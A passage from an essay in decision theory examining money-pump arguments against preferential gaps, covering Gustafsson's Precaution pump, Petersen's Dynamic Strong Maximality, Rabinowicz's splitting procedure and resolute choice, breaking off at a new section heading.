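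3. Suppose it can reach node 2 without an irrational choice. By step 2, going on is irrational at node 1 or 2, so it must be irrational at node 2, and the agent would take A−− there. Node 1 is then a choice between A− and A−−, and since the agent prefers A−, it is irrational to go on. So this supposition is also false.

If the agent can't reach even node 2 without an irrational choice, it must take A− at node 1.

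### From the loss to the preferences

Showing that the agent's preferences are irrational requires further premises. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley stresses that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they rest on such premises, which are substantive and may be false.

Under what Gustafsson calls the Principle of Unexploitability, it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free. In the Precaution pump, the agent could have kept A by declining every offer, so taking A− violates this principle.

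Under another premise, the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, preferences that force such a violation in one possible situation are irrational in all situations. Together, the premises imply that gaps are irrational, because a rational agent with a gap would have to take A− in the Precaution pump even though rationality forbids it to do so. The situation must at least be possible, which Gustafsson acknowledges is a substantial assumption, because some outcomes may not be able to occur in the order that a pump requires.

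The Precaution pump also needs suitable sourings of both A and B, but a preferential gap, as Gustafsson uses the term, need only survive some souring of one of them. He therefore assumes Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity, the principle that if a gap survives some souring of one option, it also survives some souring of the other. He reasons that a gap reflects some kind of perplexity about how the options compare. If this perplexity persists when one option is made slightly worse, it should also persist when the other is made slightly worse instead.

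This premise is the least troublesome. It holds for any agent whose gaps come from a range of weights, if its options can get worse by small enough amounts. If X is worth more than Y at one weight and less at another, making either option worse by a small enough amount changes neither ranking. One might object that some options, such as never having existed, have no slightly worse version. Gustafsson replies that expected utility theory can be restricted to outcomes that the agent could face in some decision.

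A more serious objection, which several philosophers have raised against money pumps in general, is that the agent may be unable to secure A, because at node 1 it can't make its later self refuse every trade. Gustafsson, discussing circular preferences, replies that the preferences are still at fault, because their circularity prevents the agent from securing the better result.

This reply is less convincing for gaps. An agent with circular preferences will later give up the better result, because by then it will prefer something else. At node 4 of the Precaution pump, the two-ends agent doesn't prefer B− to A, so its preferences leave it free to take A. It stops at node 1 only because it might not take A at node 4. Whether the reply works for gaps therefore depends on whether rationality requires an agent to avoid choices that it might, but need not, make badly.

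### The supports of the precaution principle

Gustafsson derives the precaution principle from four others.

- The Irrationality of Single Sourings: if an agent can take X or go on to a choice between X− and Y, and it knows this and prefers X to X−, then going on and taking X− violates a requirement of rationality.
- Rational Decomposition: if an agent makes a series of choices that violates a requirement of rationality, and its beliefs and preferences are not irrational, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
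- Decision-Tree Separability: what it is rational to choose now depends only on the options still open, not on those given up.
- Future-Choice Independence: whether a choice, belief or preference is rational now does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later. It may depend on what the agent expects to choose.

Suppose the two-ends agent goes on at node 1 of the Single-Souring pump and has not been irrational in any way. If it took A− at node 2, its earlier beliefs and preferences would be the same, since a later choice does not change the past, and by Future-Choice Independence they would still not be irrational. But the series of choices would be irrational by the Irrationality of Single Sourings, so by Rational Decomposition at least one of the two choices would be irrational.

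The irrational choice would have to be the one at node 1, not the one at node 2. A is no longer available at node 2, so by Separability only the comparison between A− and B matters there, and the agent doesn't prefer B to A−. By Future-Choice Independence, going on at node 1 would be just as irrational if the agent then took B at node 2. So going on at node 1 would be irrational whatever the agent does next, which contradicts the supposition.

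Gustafsson adds that this matches what the agent would regret. If it ended up with A−, it would regret giving up A, but it would have no reason to regret turning down B, which it doesn't prefer to A−.

Gustafsson once held a view that conflicts with Future-Choice Independence. In 2016 he argued that taking A− at node 2 is not irrational, but makes the earlier choice to go on irrational. If the agent had taken B instead, going on would have been rational. On that view the precaution principle fails, because an agent that goes on and takes B has done nothing wrong. He now finds it implausible that the rationality of a choice could depend on later events. His newer view is more useful to an agent at node 1, who must decide whether to go on before knowing what will follow. But on the older view, we can criticise an agent who ends up with A− without criticising every agent who leaves A.

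The Irrationality of Single Sourings is more doubtful, partly because Gustafsson discounts the agent's loss in the Dual-Souring pump on the ground that nobody exploits the agent. Yet this principle condemns a series of choices whether or not anyone exploits the agent, and the Precaution pump relies on the principle in a case without exploitation. At node 3, the agent still has A, and the danger is that it will go on to take B− when it could have had B. But it never had B, so it would not be paying for something it could have kept.

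The endless series of offers gives no reason to doubt the principle in a tree with only two choices, so Gustafsson could hold that a dominated result is irrational in any finite tree. But then he would hardly need the Precaution pump. In the Dual-Souring pump, the series that ends in A− would be irrational because the agent could have had A, and by the same reasoning as before, going to node 2 would be irrational. Going to node 3 would likewise be irrational because of the series that ends in B−. Every choice at node 1 would then be irrational, and by Preferential Invulnerability, so would the agent's preferences. Anyone who doubts this shorter argument should also doubt the reasoning about node 3 of the Precaution pump.

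### Must an irrational series contain an irrational choice?

Rabinowicz (2012), in *Value Relations Revisited*, proposed a counterexample to Rational Decomposition. As Gustafsson presents it, an agent is undecided between two complete rankings. One ranks B above A above A−, and the other ranks A above A− above B. For the two-ends agent, the weights 0.4 and 0.6 give these rankings. In the Single-Souring pump, swapping A for B isn't irrational, since B is better on one ranking, and neither is swapping B for A−, since A− is better on the other. But Rabinowicz argues that making both swaps is irrational, because A is better than A− on both rankings.

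Gustafsson objects that the agent in this example is short-sighted. It assesses the first swap as if no other choice would follow, while an agent that knows the tree should consider where the swap could lead. Rabinowicz, in correspondence with him, suggested a way to repair the example. If the agent is wrongly confident that it would keep B, it has a reason to make the first swap even though it looks ahead.

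Gustafsson answers the repaired example with his main argument for Rational Decomposition. An agent makes the choices in a series one at a time. If a requirement forbids the series but no requirement forbids any choice at the moment the agent makes it, the requirement can't guide the agent away from completing the series. If the requirement does forbid the last choice once the agent has made the earlier ones, then that choice is irrational, and the example is no longer a counterexample.

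This counts against requirements that apply only to a whole series. We can do without them either by accepting Gustafsson's conclusion that some choice in the series is irrational, or by denying that the series is irrational. The agent in the repaired example expected to end up with B, which it doesn't rank below A. When it turned out to be wrong, A was no longer available, and it took one of two options that it couldn't rank. It ended up worse off than it needed to be, but it never knowingly chose to be worse off. If that makes the series rational, the example counts against the Irrationality of Single Sourings and not against Rational Decomposition.

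Rational Decomposition is easier to defend against other apparent counterexamples. In Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a person accepts money for each of many tiny increases in an electric current and ends up in agony that no sum could make up for. The series as a whole seems unreasonable even though each step seems reasonable. Gustafsson replies that the person's preferences are circular, since they prefer each setting to the one before but the first to the last. Rational Decomposition applies only to agents whose preferences are not irrational, and he has a separate money pump against circular preferences.

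Doing two things together can also be wrong even when doing either alone is not. But in these cases the agent decides about both at once. If it makes the choices one after the other, it can take the first into account when making the second.

### An agent that is sure of its later choice

The precaution principle is most puzzling when the agent knows what it will do. Suppose it always settles gaps the same way, say by keeping whatever it has, and so is certain at node 1 of the Single-Souring pump that it would keep B at node 2. Going on then seems no different from choosing B directly. Choosing B over A in a single choice would not be irrational, so it is hard to see why going on should be.

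Gustafsson replies that his derivation makes no assumptions about what the agent believes, so its premises should be no less plausible when the agent is certain. He suspects that the puzzlement comes from the thought that if an agent is certain it will follow some rule for settling gaps, it would be irrational to break that rule at node 2. This would block his argument, because the blame for ending up with A− would fall on the later choice. But that thought conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability, which he defends separately.

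The reply shows that an objector must reject one of the four supports, but it need not be Separability. An agent can know from experience how it settles gaps without being obliged to keep settling them that way, just as someone can be sure of picking the window seat although the aisle seat would be equally reasonable. If such an agent surprised itself by taking A−, the case would be like the repaired example. One can say that the agent misjudged what it would do, and that its choice to go on was reasonable given what it knew about itself.

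Gustafsson also argues for precaution more directly, though he considers this argument slightly less conclusive. If the agent goes on from A, it could end up with A−, which is worse than A, and it has nothing to gain because it prefers neither B nor A− to A. So the agent should keep A. Gustafsson generalises this into a rule he calls precautionary backward induction, which can replace the precaution principle in the Precaution pump.

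This reasoning works well for an agent that is indifferent between A and B. With a fixed weight of 0.5, both are worth 5 and A− is worth 4.5. If the agent thinks it would take A− with probability p, going on is worth 5 − 0.5p. This is less than 5 for any p above zero, so even a tiny risk of taking A− breaks the tie.

With a gap, there is no tie to break. If the two-ends agent applies its range of weights to lotteries, it prefers keeping A to going on only if it thinks the probability p that it would take A− is at least 5/6. Below that, it has a gap between the two. At w = 0.4, keeping A is worth 4 and going on is worth 3.6p + 6(1 − p), or 6 − 2.4p, which is more than 4 when p is below 5/6. At w = 0.6, keeping A is worth 6 and going on is worth 4 + 1.4p, which is always less.

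The same is true in the Precaution pump. At node 3 the agent prefers B to going on only if it expects to take B− with a probability of at least 5/6. If it would take B at node 3, then at node 1 it prefers A− to going on only if it expects to take A−− with a probability of at least 6/7. Being unsure what it would do, or expecting to pick at random with equal chances, isn't enough to meet the condition at node 1. The precaution principle therefore requires more than the agent's own preferences, which lead it to take A− at node 1 only if it is confident that it would later choose badly.

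## Can an agent with gaps avoid losses by planning ahead?

Going on in the Precaution pump is risky for the two-ends agent only because it might turn down B at the third node and then take B− at the fourth. If it followed a rule against doing this, it could refuse every trade and keep A. Several rules would prevent this, but some make the agent miss gains, and others leave it vulnerable to losses in other decision trees.

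In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) sets two standards for an agent with gaps. The agent is unexploitable if no forcing money pump works against it, meaning its preferences never compel it to take a loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences allow it. Opportunism is harder to achieve because a gap allows the agent several choices, some of which lead to dominated results.

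### Trading only for something better

Under the veto rule, an agent trades only for something it strictly prefers to what it holds. It behaves like a committee with one member for each admissible weight, where any member can veto a trade that is worse at that member's weight.

Each trade gives such an agent something it prefers, so if its preferences are transitive, it can't end up with something worse than it started with. In the Single-Souring pump it keeps A, because it doesn't prefer B to A. In the Precaution pump it also keeps A, because it declines every offer.

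But the veto rule can make the agent miss a sure gain. Suppose the two-ends agent starts with A−, and knows that it faces these choices:

- Node 1: keep A−, or swap it for B and go on.
- Node 2: keep B, or swap it for A.

Two swaps would turn A− into A. The agent refuses the first because it doesn't prefer B to A−, so it never gets the chance to make the second. It finishes with nine points on the first end instead of ten and gains nothing on the second end.

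The missed gain can be much larger than one point. B is unranked against both (7, 0) and (14, 0), so an agent that starts with (7, 0) could double its score by swapping (7, 0) for B and then B for (14, 0), but the veto rule forbids both swaps.

According to Petersen, Wentworth and Lorell have argued that agents with gaps play strictly dominated strategies. That is true of an agent that follows the veto rule in this tree, but the rule is at fault. The agent's preferences don't require it to refuse B, since it doesn't prefer A− to B either.

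The veto rule also applies only when the agent holds something it can keep. At the first node of the Dual-Souring pump, both options lead only to further choices, so the agent has no trade to accept or refuse and the rule does not help it choose.

### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley proposes a rule that leaves the agent freer to trade. The agent must not choose anything it strictly disprefers to an option it previously turned down. In the Single-Souring pump, the agent may still give up A, but the rule then forbids A−, so it takes B.

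Thornley shows that such a rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between Y and Z. If Y is worse than A, the rule forbids Y, so the agent must take Z. This goes against its preferences only if it prefers Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than A. The agent would have foreseen that both options were worse than A, and it would have taken A when it could.

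Thornley concludes that an agent with this rule is immune to all money pumps for completeness. But as worded, the rule covers only options that the agent has already turned down. At node 1 of the Precaution pump, the agent hasn't turned anything down yet, so the rule allows it to take A−. Its preferences also allow this if it expects that going on would end in B. The agent is no longer under pressure to give up a point, but it is still allowed to. For the same reason, an agent that starts with A− and could reach A by way of B may keep A−.

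To fix this problem, the agent also has to consider results it could still reach. The obvious way is to compare whole plans and discard any that is worse than another.

### Strong Maximality

If an agent's preferences are transitive, it can apply Sen's rule, maximality, and choose any maximal plan. Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that an agent with incomplete preferences need not have transitive ones, and that it then needs a stricter rule. (He is not Seamus Bradley, who wrote *Pick the sugar*.)

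His example is a teacher who knows students' marks only within a range.

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher counts one student as better than another in a subject only if their ranges don't overlap. Ann is better than Bob at maths and not clearly worse at English, so the teacher ranks her above him. Bob and Carol are each better than the other at one subject, so the teacher ranks them equal. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, so the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require the teacher to rank Ann at least as high as Carol. Richard Bradley thinks the teacher may rank them this way but doesn't have to.

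If the teacher has one prize to give, maximality permits giving it to Ann or to Carol, since nobody ranks above Carol. That seems wrong, because Carol ties with Bob, and Bob is out of the running because of Ann. Richard Bradley holds that if an agent is indifferent between two available options, it should be willing to choose both or neither. His rule, Strong Maximality, works by elimination:

1. Remove every option to which the agent strictly prefers some other available option.
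2. Remove every option that the agent is indifferent to and that ties with one already removed.
3. Repeat the second step until it removes nothing more.

The agent may choose anything that is left. In the example, the teacher removes Bob and then Carol, and gives the prize to Ann.

Elimination can leave the agent with nothing to choose. Suppose an agent is indifferent between X and Y, and between Y and Z, but prefers Z to X. It removes X because it prefers Z, then Y because Y ties with X, then Z because Z ties with Y. Ruling this out requires Suzumura consistency, a condition that the economist Kotaro Suzumura introduced in 1976. The condition is that if an agent weakly prefers each option in a series to the next, it doesn't strictly prefer the last to the first. Richard Bradley proves that, when there are finitely many options, Strong Maximality always leaves the agent something to choose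 if and only if its preferences are Suzumura consistent.

An agent's preferences can be completed exactly when they are Suzumura consistent, so any agent that could complete its preferences can also use Strong Maximality.

The teacher example is a weaker case against transitivity than it seems, because Bob and Carol are each better in one respect, and the two-ends agent leaves such pairs unranked. If the teacher did the same, the ranking would be transitive and Carol would be a reasonable choice for the prize. The reply to money pumps doesn't depend on this example. When preferences are transitive, as the two-ends agent's are, they are always Suzumura consistent, and Strong Maximality permits exactly the same choices as maximality.

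They also share a weakness. Suzumura consistency protects an agent only from money pumps in which preferences compel every step, although Richard Bradley remarks without that qualification that Suzumura consistent preferences aren't vulnerable to money pumps. The two-ends agent is Suzumura consistent, but it may still end up with A− if it applies Strong Maximality separately at each node of the Single-Souring pump.

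### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen amends the rule so that the agent applies it to plans and takes account of how those plans compared earlier. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, a plan is permissible at a node if it meets two conditions:

- (a) it is strongly maximal among the plans available at that node;
- (b) no other plan that meets (a) was more choiceworthy earlier.

Petersen also words condition (b) as saying that no other such plan dominated this one earlier. "Dominated" must mean "was more choiceworthy, given the options available then", which doesn't require the agent to have preferred one remaining plan to the other. At node 2 of the Single-Souring pump, the remaining plans lead to B and to A−, and the agent has never preferred B to A−. But at node 1, when A was also available, A ruled out the plan that leads to A−, and nothing ruled out the plan that leads to B. So B was more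 choiceworthy, and the agent must take it.

Condition (b) only breaks ties between plans that already meet (a). It never requires the agent to choose an option when it prefers another available one.

The Precaution pump shows both conditions at work.

| Node | Results the agent can still reach | Results that meet (a) | Results that meet (a) and (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A−, A−−, B, A, B− | A, B | A, B |
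| 2 | A−−, B, A, B− | A, B | A, B |
| 3 | B, A, B− | A, B | A, B |
| 4 | A, B− | A, B− | A |

The agent must go on at nodes 1 and 2, because A and B both come later. At node 3 it may take B or go on. If it goes on, it must take A at node 4, since A was acceptable at the start and B− was not. Gustafsson's careful agent gave up a point immediately, but this agent ends up with A or B, and no exploiter gains anything from it.

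At the first three nodes, condition (a) is enough, because the agent only has to compare the results ahead of it. Condition (b) matters only at node 4, where the option that made B− unacceptable is no longer available. The Dual-Souring pump works the same way. The agent may go to either later node, but it must then take B at node 2 or A at node 3.

The next table compares the rules in three trees. Under "maximality at each step", the agent considers only the current trade.

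| Rule | Single-Souring pump | Precaution pump | A− for B, then B for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality at each step | A, B or A− | A, B or B− | A−, B or A |
| Veto rule | A | A | A− |
| Thornley's rule | A or B | A−, A or B | A−, B or A |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | A or B | A or B | A or B |

Dynamic Strong Maximality is the only one of the four rules that never permits a dominated result in these trees. It is also more permissive than the veto rule, which forbids the agent to swap A for B even though the agent's values don't rule out the swap.

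Petersen's later paper, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, is forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, Aumann's rejection of completeness may conflict with the common view that rationality demands consistent choices over time, even in ordinary decisions where nobody's preferences change. In response, the paper characterises the most permissive preference-based choice rule for agents who face such decisions with incomplete but transitive preferences.

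### Agents that reconsider at every step

A rule that avoids losses in three trees may still incur them in others. Petersen gives general results, which depend on how the agent thinks about its future choices.

A myopic agent doesn't consider its future choices at all. Petersen proves that if its preferences are Suzumura consistent and no chance is involved, such an agent is unexploitable even when it uses plain Strong Maximality. For its preferences to force it into a loss, it would have to move through a series of options, each strictly preferred to the last, and end up with something worse than it started with. Its preferences would then form a cycle containing a strict preference, which Suzumura consistency rules out.

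This doesn't contradict Gustafsson's claim that the Precaution pump is forcing, because Petersen counts a pump as forcing only if the agent's own preferences compel it to take each step. They don't compel it to take A− at node 1. In Gustafsson's argument, the precaution principle compels that step. The myopic agent is still not opportunistic, since in the same pump it may pass up B and then swap A for B−.

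A naive agent looks ahead at each node and picks the best plan available, without considering whether it will follow that plan, then reconsiders from scratch at the next node. This usually makes naive agents unreliable, because they start plans they later abandon. Dynamic Strong Maximality avoids this problem. Petersen proves that, in a tree without chance, a plan is permissible at one node if and only if the rest of it is permissible at the next node it passes through.

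One half of this result means that a plan acceptable now stays acceptable, so the agent never has to abandon a plan it had reason to adopt. The other half means that a plan acceptable later was already acceptable earlier, so the agent can't drift into an outcome it ruled out at the start. Plain Strong Maximality guarantees only the first half, since in the Single-Souring pump A− is acceptable at node 2 but not at node 1. With the dynamic rule, a naive agent can reach all the outcomes that are strongly maximal at the start, and no others, so it is opportunistic.

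Extending this to trees with chance nodes takes three assumptions.

- Material Planning: the agent values a plan at a chance node by averaging over what might happen, weighted by probability. If its preferences are incomplete, it does this separately for each admissible way of valuing the outcomes.
- Preference Stability: the agent's preferences between plans don't change as it moves through the tree.
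- Plan-Independent Probabilities: the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

Judging whole plans becomes important when chance is involved. Suppose a fair coin replaces the agent's first choice in the Dual-Souring pump. After heads, the agent can take A or B−, and after tails, it can take B or A−.

| Choice after heads | Choice after tails | Average scores | Value at w = 0.4 | Value at w = 0.6 |
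|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | (5, 5) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| A | A− | (9.5, 0) | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| B− | B | (0, 9.5) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| B− | A− | (4.5, 4.5) | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The plan to take B− after heads and A− after tails is dominated, because it is worse at every weight than the plan to take A after heads and B after tails. The other three plans are unranked against each other. An agent that takes B− after heads is therefore following an acceptable plan if it would have taken B after tails, and a dominated one if it would have taken A−. Its choice after heads isn't enough to tell which. To avoid the dominated plan, the agent has to coordinate its choice after heads with the choice it would have made after tails, even though the coin can land only once.

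The third assumption excludes some strange cases, such as versions of Newcomb's problem in which a reliable predictor decides what to put in front of the agent by forecasting what the agent will do on seeing it. The probability of seeing a full box then depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Petersen points out that this assumption isn't specific to agents with gaps, because naive agents with complete preferences need it too.

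### Backward induction with a gap

A sophisticated agent uses backward induction to predict which plans it will carry out, and chooses only among those. An agent with complete preferences and no ties can always make these predictions, because one option is best at every node. An agent with a gap between its options at a node can't predict which it will choose there. This happened in the Single-Souring pump, where the agent couldn't tell whether going on would bring B or A−.

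Gustafsson deals with this by requiring the agent to guard against the worse possibility. In 1995 Rabinowicz proposed a different method, the splitting procedure. When the agent reaches a tie or a gap, it makes a copy of the whole decision problem for each option, and in each copy it assumes that it will take that option. It solves each copy separately, then compares the solutions.

In the Single-Souring pump there are two copies.

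- If the agent would take B at node 2, node 1 is a choice between A and B, and either is a solution.
- If the agent would take A− at node 2, node 1 is a choice between A and A−, and the solution is A.

The solutions are A and B. A− isn't among them, because the agent doesn't go on in the only copy where going on leads to A−.

Splitting also undoes the Precaution pump. In copies where the agent would take A at node 4 and go on at node 3, it keeps A. Other copies give B, and some give A−, for instance where the agent would take A−− at node 2 and so does better to stop at node 1. When the agent compares the solutions, it prefers A to A−, so it discards the copies that give A− and is left with A and B.

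The procedure assumes that an agent can carry out a plan as long as it would never have what Rabinowicz calls "a positive reason for deviation". A gap between two options isn't such a reason. At node 4, an agent that planned to take A doesn't prefer B− to A, so it can predict that it would have no reason to deviate.

Petersen proves that a sophisticated agent that uses splitting with plain Strong Maximality may still fail to be opportunistic if its preferences are only Suzumura consistent. This is because backward induction compares options a few at a time, and an option that Strong Maximality permits in a small set can be impermissible in a larger one.

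The teacher's prize shows how this can happen. Suppose the teacher can give the prize to Carol at once or go on to a choice between Ann and Bob. The teacher would choose Ann at the second node, so backward induction eliminates Bob. This leaves Carol and Ann at the first node, and since they are unranked, the teacher may give the prize to Carol. If the teacher had compared all three students at once, Carol's tie with Bob would have ruled her out.

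For agents with transitive preferences, planning ahead may not protect against losses if the agent reconsiders its plan later. Splitting at node 1 of the Single-Souring pump gives A or B. But if the agent goes on, intending to take B, and works out the problem afresh at node 2, only B and A− remain, and both are maximal in that smaller set. The agent then has no positive reason to depart from its plan, but no reason to keep to it either.

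In both examples, the agent may choose something from a set of two options that it could not choose from a set of three. Richard Bradley shows that maximality and Strong Maximality both behave like this, and he doesn't think it is a defect. If X and Y are incomparable and the agent then gains an option that is better than X but not better than Y, it should no longer be willing to choose X, but it may still choose Y.

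A sophisticated agent therefore needs to judge the options that remain by how they compared in the larger set, and condition (b) makes it do so. At node 2 of the Single-Souring pump, A− fails condition (b) because B was acceptable among the options at the start and A− wasn't. Carol fails for the same reason, since Ann was acceptable among the three students and Carol wasn't. Petersen proves that, in a tree without chance, backward induction with splitting and Dynamic Strong Maximality always leads a Suzumura consistent agent to a strongly maximal result.

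Petersen extends this result to trees with chance nodes, assuming only Material Planning and Preference Stability. The probability of an event may depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards, so the result also covers problems with a predictor. The sophisticated agent can handle these cases because it considers only plans that it would carry out.

### Options that are gone

These results undermine the claim that an agent with gaps must eventually play a dominated strategy. The agent can avoid doing so in every decision tree it understands, without acting against any of its preferences or settling on a weight for its two ends. The results don't show that a rational agent would follow the rule that makes this possible, or that an agent following it would still behave like an agent with gaps.

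Gustafsson could accept much of Dynamic Strong Maximality. He agrees that it is wrong to leave A and then take A−, but he thinks the mistake is leaving A, whereas under the rule the mistake is the later choice of A−.

The disagreement is easiest to see at the end of the Precaution pump. Under the rule, an agent that reaches node 4 after turning down B must take A, but an agent with the same preferences that began at node 4 could take either A or B−. The two agents have the same options with the same results, and differ only in that one of them could have had B earlier. Under Decision-Tree Separability, on which Gustafsson's precaution principle rests, that difference can't affect what it is rational to choose.

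## Is it rational to keep to a plan when nothing still favours it?

Two agents at node 4 may differ because one of them has a plan. That agent refused the earlier offers because it meant to finish with A, and it can take A now for the same reason. Philosophers call keeping to a plan in this way resolute choice. If resolute choice is rational, an agent with gaps in its preferences can go on through the Precaution pump without guarding against its own last choice.

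### McClennen's resolute agent

Gustafsson defines a resolute agent as one that follows the plans it has adopted even where it would have chosen differently without them. The best-known defence of this idea is Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). McClennen derived the standard principles of ordering and independence from several plausible conditions on choice over time. But he argued that these conditions can conflict, and that the usual case for the principles fails once we weaken the conditions to avoid the conflict.

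Much of the earlier work on choice over time concerned preferences that change. The technical parts of a 1950s article by the economist Robert Strotz, which McClennen discusses in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, deal mostly with people who overvalue consumption in the near future. Such a person might plan to save next month's pay and then, on payday, prefer to spend it. A sophisticated person predicts this and looks for a plan they will carry out. A resolute person saves the money because they decided to.

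Why should the person on payday obey the person who made the plan? The philosopher Adrian Piper sets out McClennen's answer in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*. The earlier self is a controlling self, and the later self is not completely independent of it. The later self also has an incentive to comply when resolute choice gives the best result for both selves together. Piper notes in *McClennen on Resolute Choice* that McClennen regarded weakness of will as a "sign of imperfect rationality".

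The two-ends agent can keep to its plan more easily, because at node 4 it doesn't prefer B− to A and so has no temptation to resist. For the same reason, if it drops its plan there and takes B−, McClennen's diagnosis of weakness of will doesn't fit, and any fault in its choice must be something else.

### Resolve against a contrary preference

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice seems plausible only until someone spells out how it works. He distinguishes six versions, and the candidate who ranks the dean's three posts in a circle (full above associate, associate above assistant, assistant above full) is a good test for the first five. Suppose he holds the full professorship and knows that the dean will make these offers, stopping as soon as he accepts one:

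- Node 1: pay $20 to keep the full professorship and end the dealings, or go on.
- Node 2: swap the full professorship for the associate one, or go on.
- Node 3: swap the full professorship for the assistant one, or keep it.

At node 3 he would take the assistant post. At node 2 he would take the associate post, because he prefers it to the assistant one. So at node 1 he pays the $20, assuming he still prefers the full professorship to the associate one after paying. A resolute candidate would plan to refuse all three offers, and would keep both the full professorship and the $20. But it is hard to see how he would refuse the last offer when he prefers to accept it.

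On the first version, the Counter-Preferential Approach, the candidate acts against his preference. Gustafsson objects that the candidate's preferences already reflect everything he cares about, so nothing else could make refusing reasonable. The philosopher David Gauthier defended the approach by arguing that the candidate does better by carrying out the plan than he would have done by never adopting it. Gustafsson, citing Michael Bratman, replies that this may be a good reason to adopt the plan at node 1, but that by node 3 the alternative to carrying it out has changed from a $20 loss to the assistant post, which he prefers to the plan's outcome.

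On the Revision Approach, the candidate changes his preferences when he adopts the plan, so that he prefers the full professorship at every later node. He keeps his money, but only because he has given up the circular preferences that the money-pump argument targets. Gustafsson adds that changing one's preferences is a further option that belongs in the decision tree. It could have drawbacks serious enough to make it unattractive, and the candidate would then face the original problem again.

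On the Constraint Approach, adopting a plan makes the agent unable to deviate from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible, since people who have made a plan can still break it. If the candidate could make himself unable to break his plan, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast, doing so would also be an extra option, and it might have drawbacks.

The Second-Order Approach leaves the candidate's preference for the assistant post in place but adds a higher-order preference for being steadfast that overrides it. Gustafsson replies that if the candidate cares about steadfastness, it should already count in his overall preferences. The axioms of expected utility theory apply to those overall preferences, so the second level is unnecessary.

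The Fine-Grained Approach applies this advice by including in each outcome whether the agent kept to his plan. At node 3 the candidate chooses between keeping the full professorship as planned and taking the assistant post in breach of his plan. He can prefer to keep the professorship here while still preferring the assistant post when no plan is involved. Gustafsson accepts that the original money pump may then be impossible, because each outcome now includes facts about the tree that led to it. But he objects that it's irrational to care about sticking to a plan for its own sake once the reasons for adopting it no longer apply.

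There must be some limit on how finely outcomes can be divided. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, recalls Broome's argument that without one, no preferences would count as circular and the ban on circular preferences would be empty. It is less clear where the limit should fall. The economist Mark Machina described a mother who can give a treat to Abigail or to Benjamin. She is indifferent between the two but prefers tossing a coin to simply choosing. Once Abigail wins, the mother prefers to give her the treat, apparently because of a toss that is already over. Gustafsson replies that the outcomes differ, because giving Benjamin the treat after that toss would be unfair. He thinks it is rational to care about fairness, but not about whether one keeps to a past plan.

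The Fine-Grained Approach is also less useful for gaps than it appears. Caring only a little about keeping to its plans would not settle the two-ends agent's choice at node 4, because two options can remain incomparable when one is slightly improved. At w = 0.4, A is worth 4 and B− is worth 5.4. Keeping to the plan would therefore have to be worth at least 1.4, more than a third of A's worth at that weight, before the agent preferred A at every weight.

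### The Conservative Approach

The sixth version requires much less. Under the Conservative Approach, which Gustafsson traces to a 1995 paper by Rabinowicz, an agent that has adopted a plan keeps to it unless it prefers to deviate. This doesn't help the candidate, who prefers to deviate at node 3, but it helps the two-ends agent. If that agent has planned to refuse every offer in the Precaution pump, it takes A at node 4, because it doesn't prefer B−. Since it can predict this, it doesn't need to take A− at the start.

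None of the five earlier objections applies. The agent doesn't act against its preferences or change them, it can still deviate from the plan, and it needn't value keeping to a plan for its own sake.

Gustafsson grants that if rationality required the Conservative Approach, his argument for completeness would fail. In the Single-Souring pump, an agent could then reasonably leave A with a plan to take B, and would be irrational only if it broke that plan.

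The approach isn't quite adequate as a requirement, though, because it gives no guidance to an agent that reaches node 4 without a plan. McClennen could avoid this problem because he accepted that what an agent would have resolved, had it considered the matter, can be relevant even if it never made a resolution.

The Conservative Approach is also too strict. Suppose the agent plans to keep A but changes its mind at node 3 and takes B. The Conservative Approach forbids this change because the agent doesn't prefer B to A. Yet the agent has lost nothing according to its own preferences, since it doesn't rank B below anything it gave up. Dynamic Strong Maximality allows the switch and forbids only the later choice of B−, whether or not the agent ever formed a plan. So a defender of gaps doesn't need a general duty to keep to plans. It would be enough if rationality forbade an agent to deviate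 to something worse than a result it could have had.

Even this narrower requirement conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability.

### Is the lost option a sunk cost?

In Gustafsson's argument against the Conservative Approach, the agent planned to finish with A but didn't prefer A to B−. It ruled out finishing with B− only because it could have had B instead. At node 4, it knows that B is no longer available, so it has lost its only reason against B−. The missed chance of B is a sunk cost, which a rational agent ignores.

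Keeping to the plan is less like the sunk-cost fallacy than it looks. In the usual example of that fallacy, someone sits through a dull film because they paid for the ticket, although they would rather leave. Their mistake is to let a past payment override a present preference. An agent that takes A at node 4 because of its history overrides no preference, since it doesn't prefer B− to A. Considering its history doesn't make the agent worse off by its own standards, and in this tree it prevents a dominated result.

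Gustafsson asks why the lost option should matter at all, an objection that applies even if taking sunk costs into account does no harm. One answer is forward induction, in which an agent assumes that its earlier choices were rational. In the Single-Souring pump, leaving A is rational only if the agent goes on to take B, so an agent that assumes it was rational to leave A must take B. Gustafsson replies that game theorists normally apply this reasoning to other players, whose past moves may help to predict their future ones. At the last node, the agent has no future moves to predict, so Gustafsson sees no reason for it to care whether its first choice was rational.

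This is a good reply to forward induction. If leaving A was a mistake, taking B would not undo it. But the plan itself might still give the agent a reason to follow it, so the dispute is then about what an agent commits itself to when it forms an intention.

### Do intentions give reasons?

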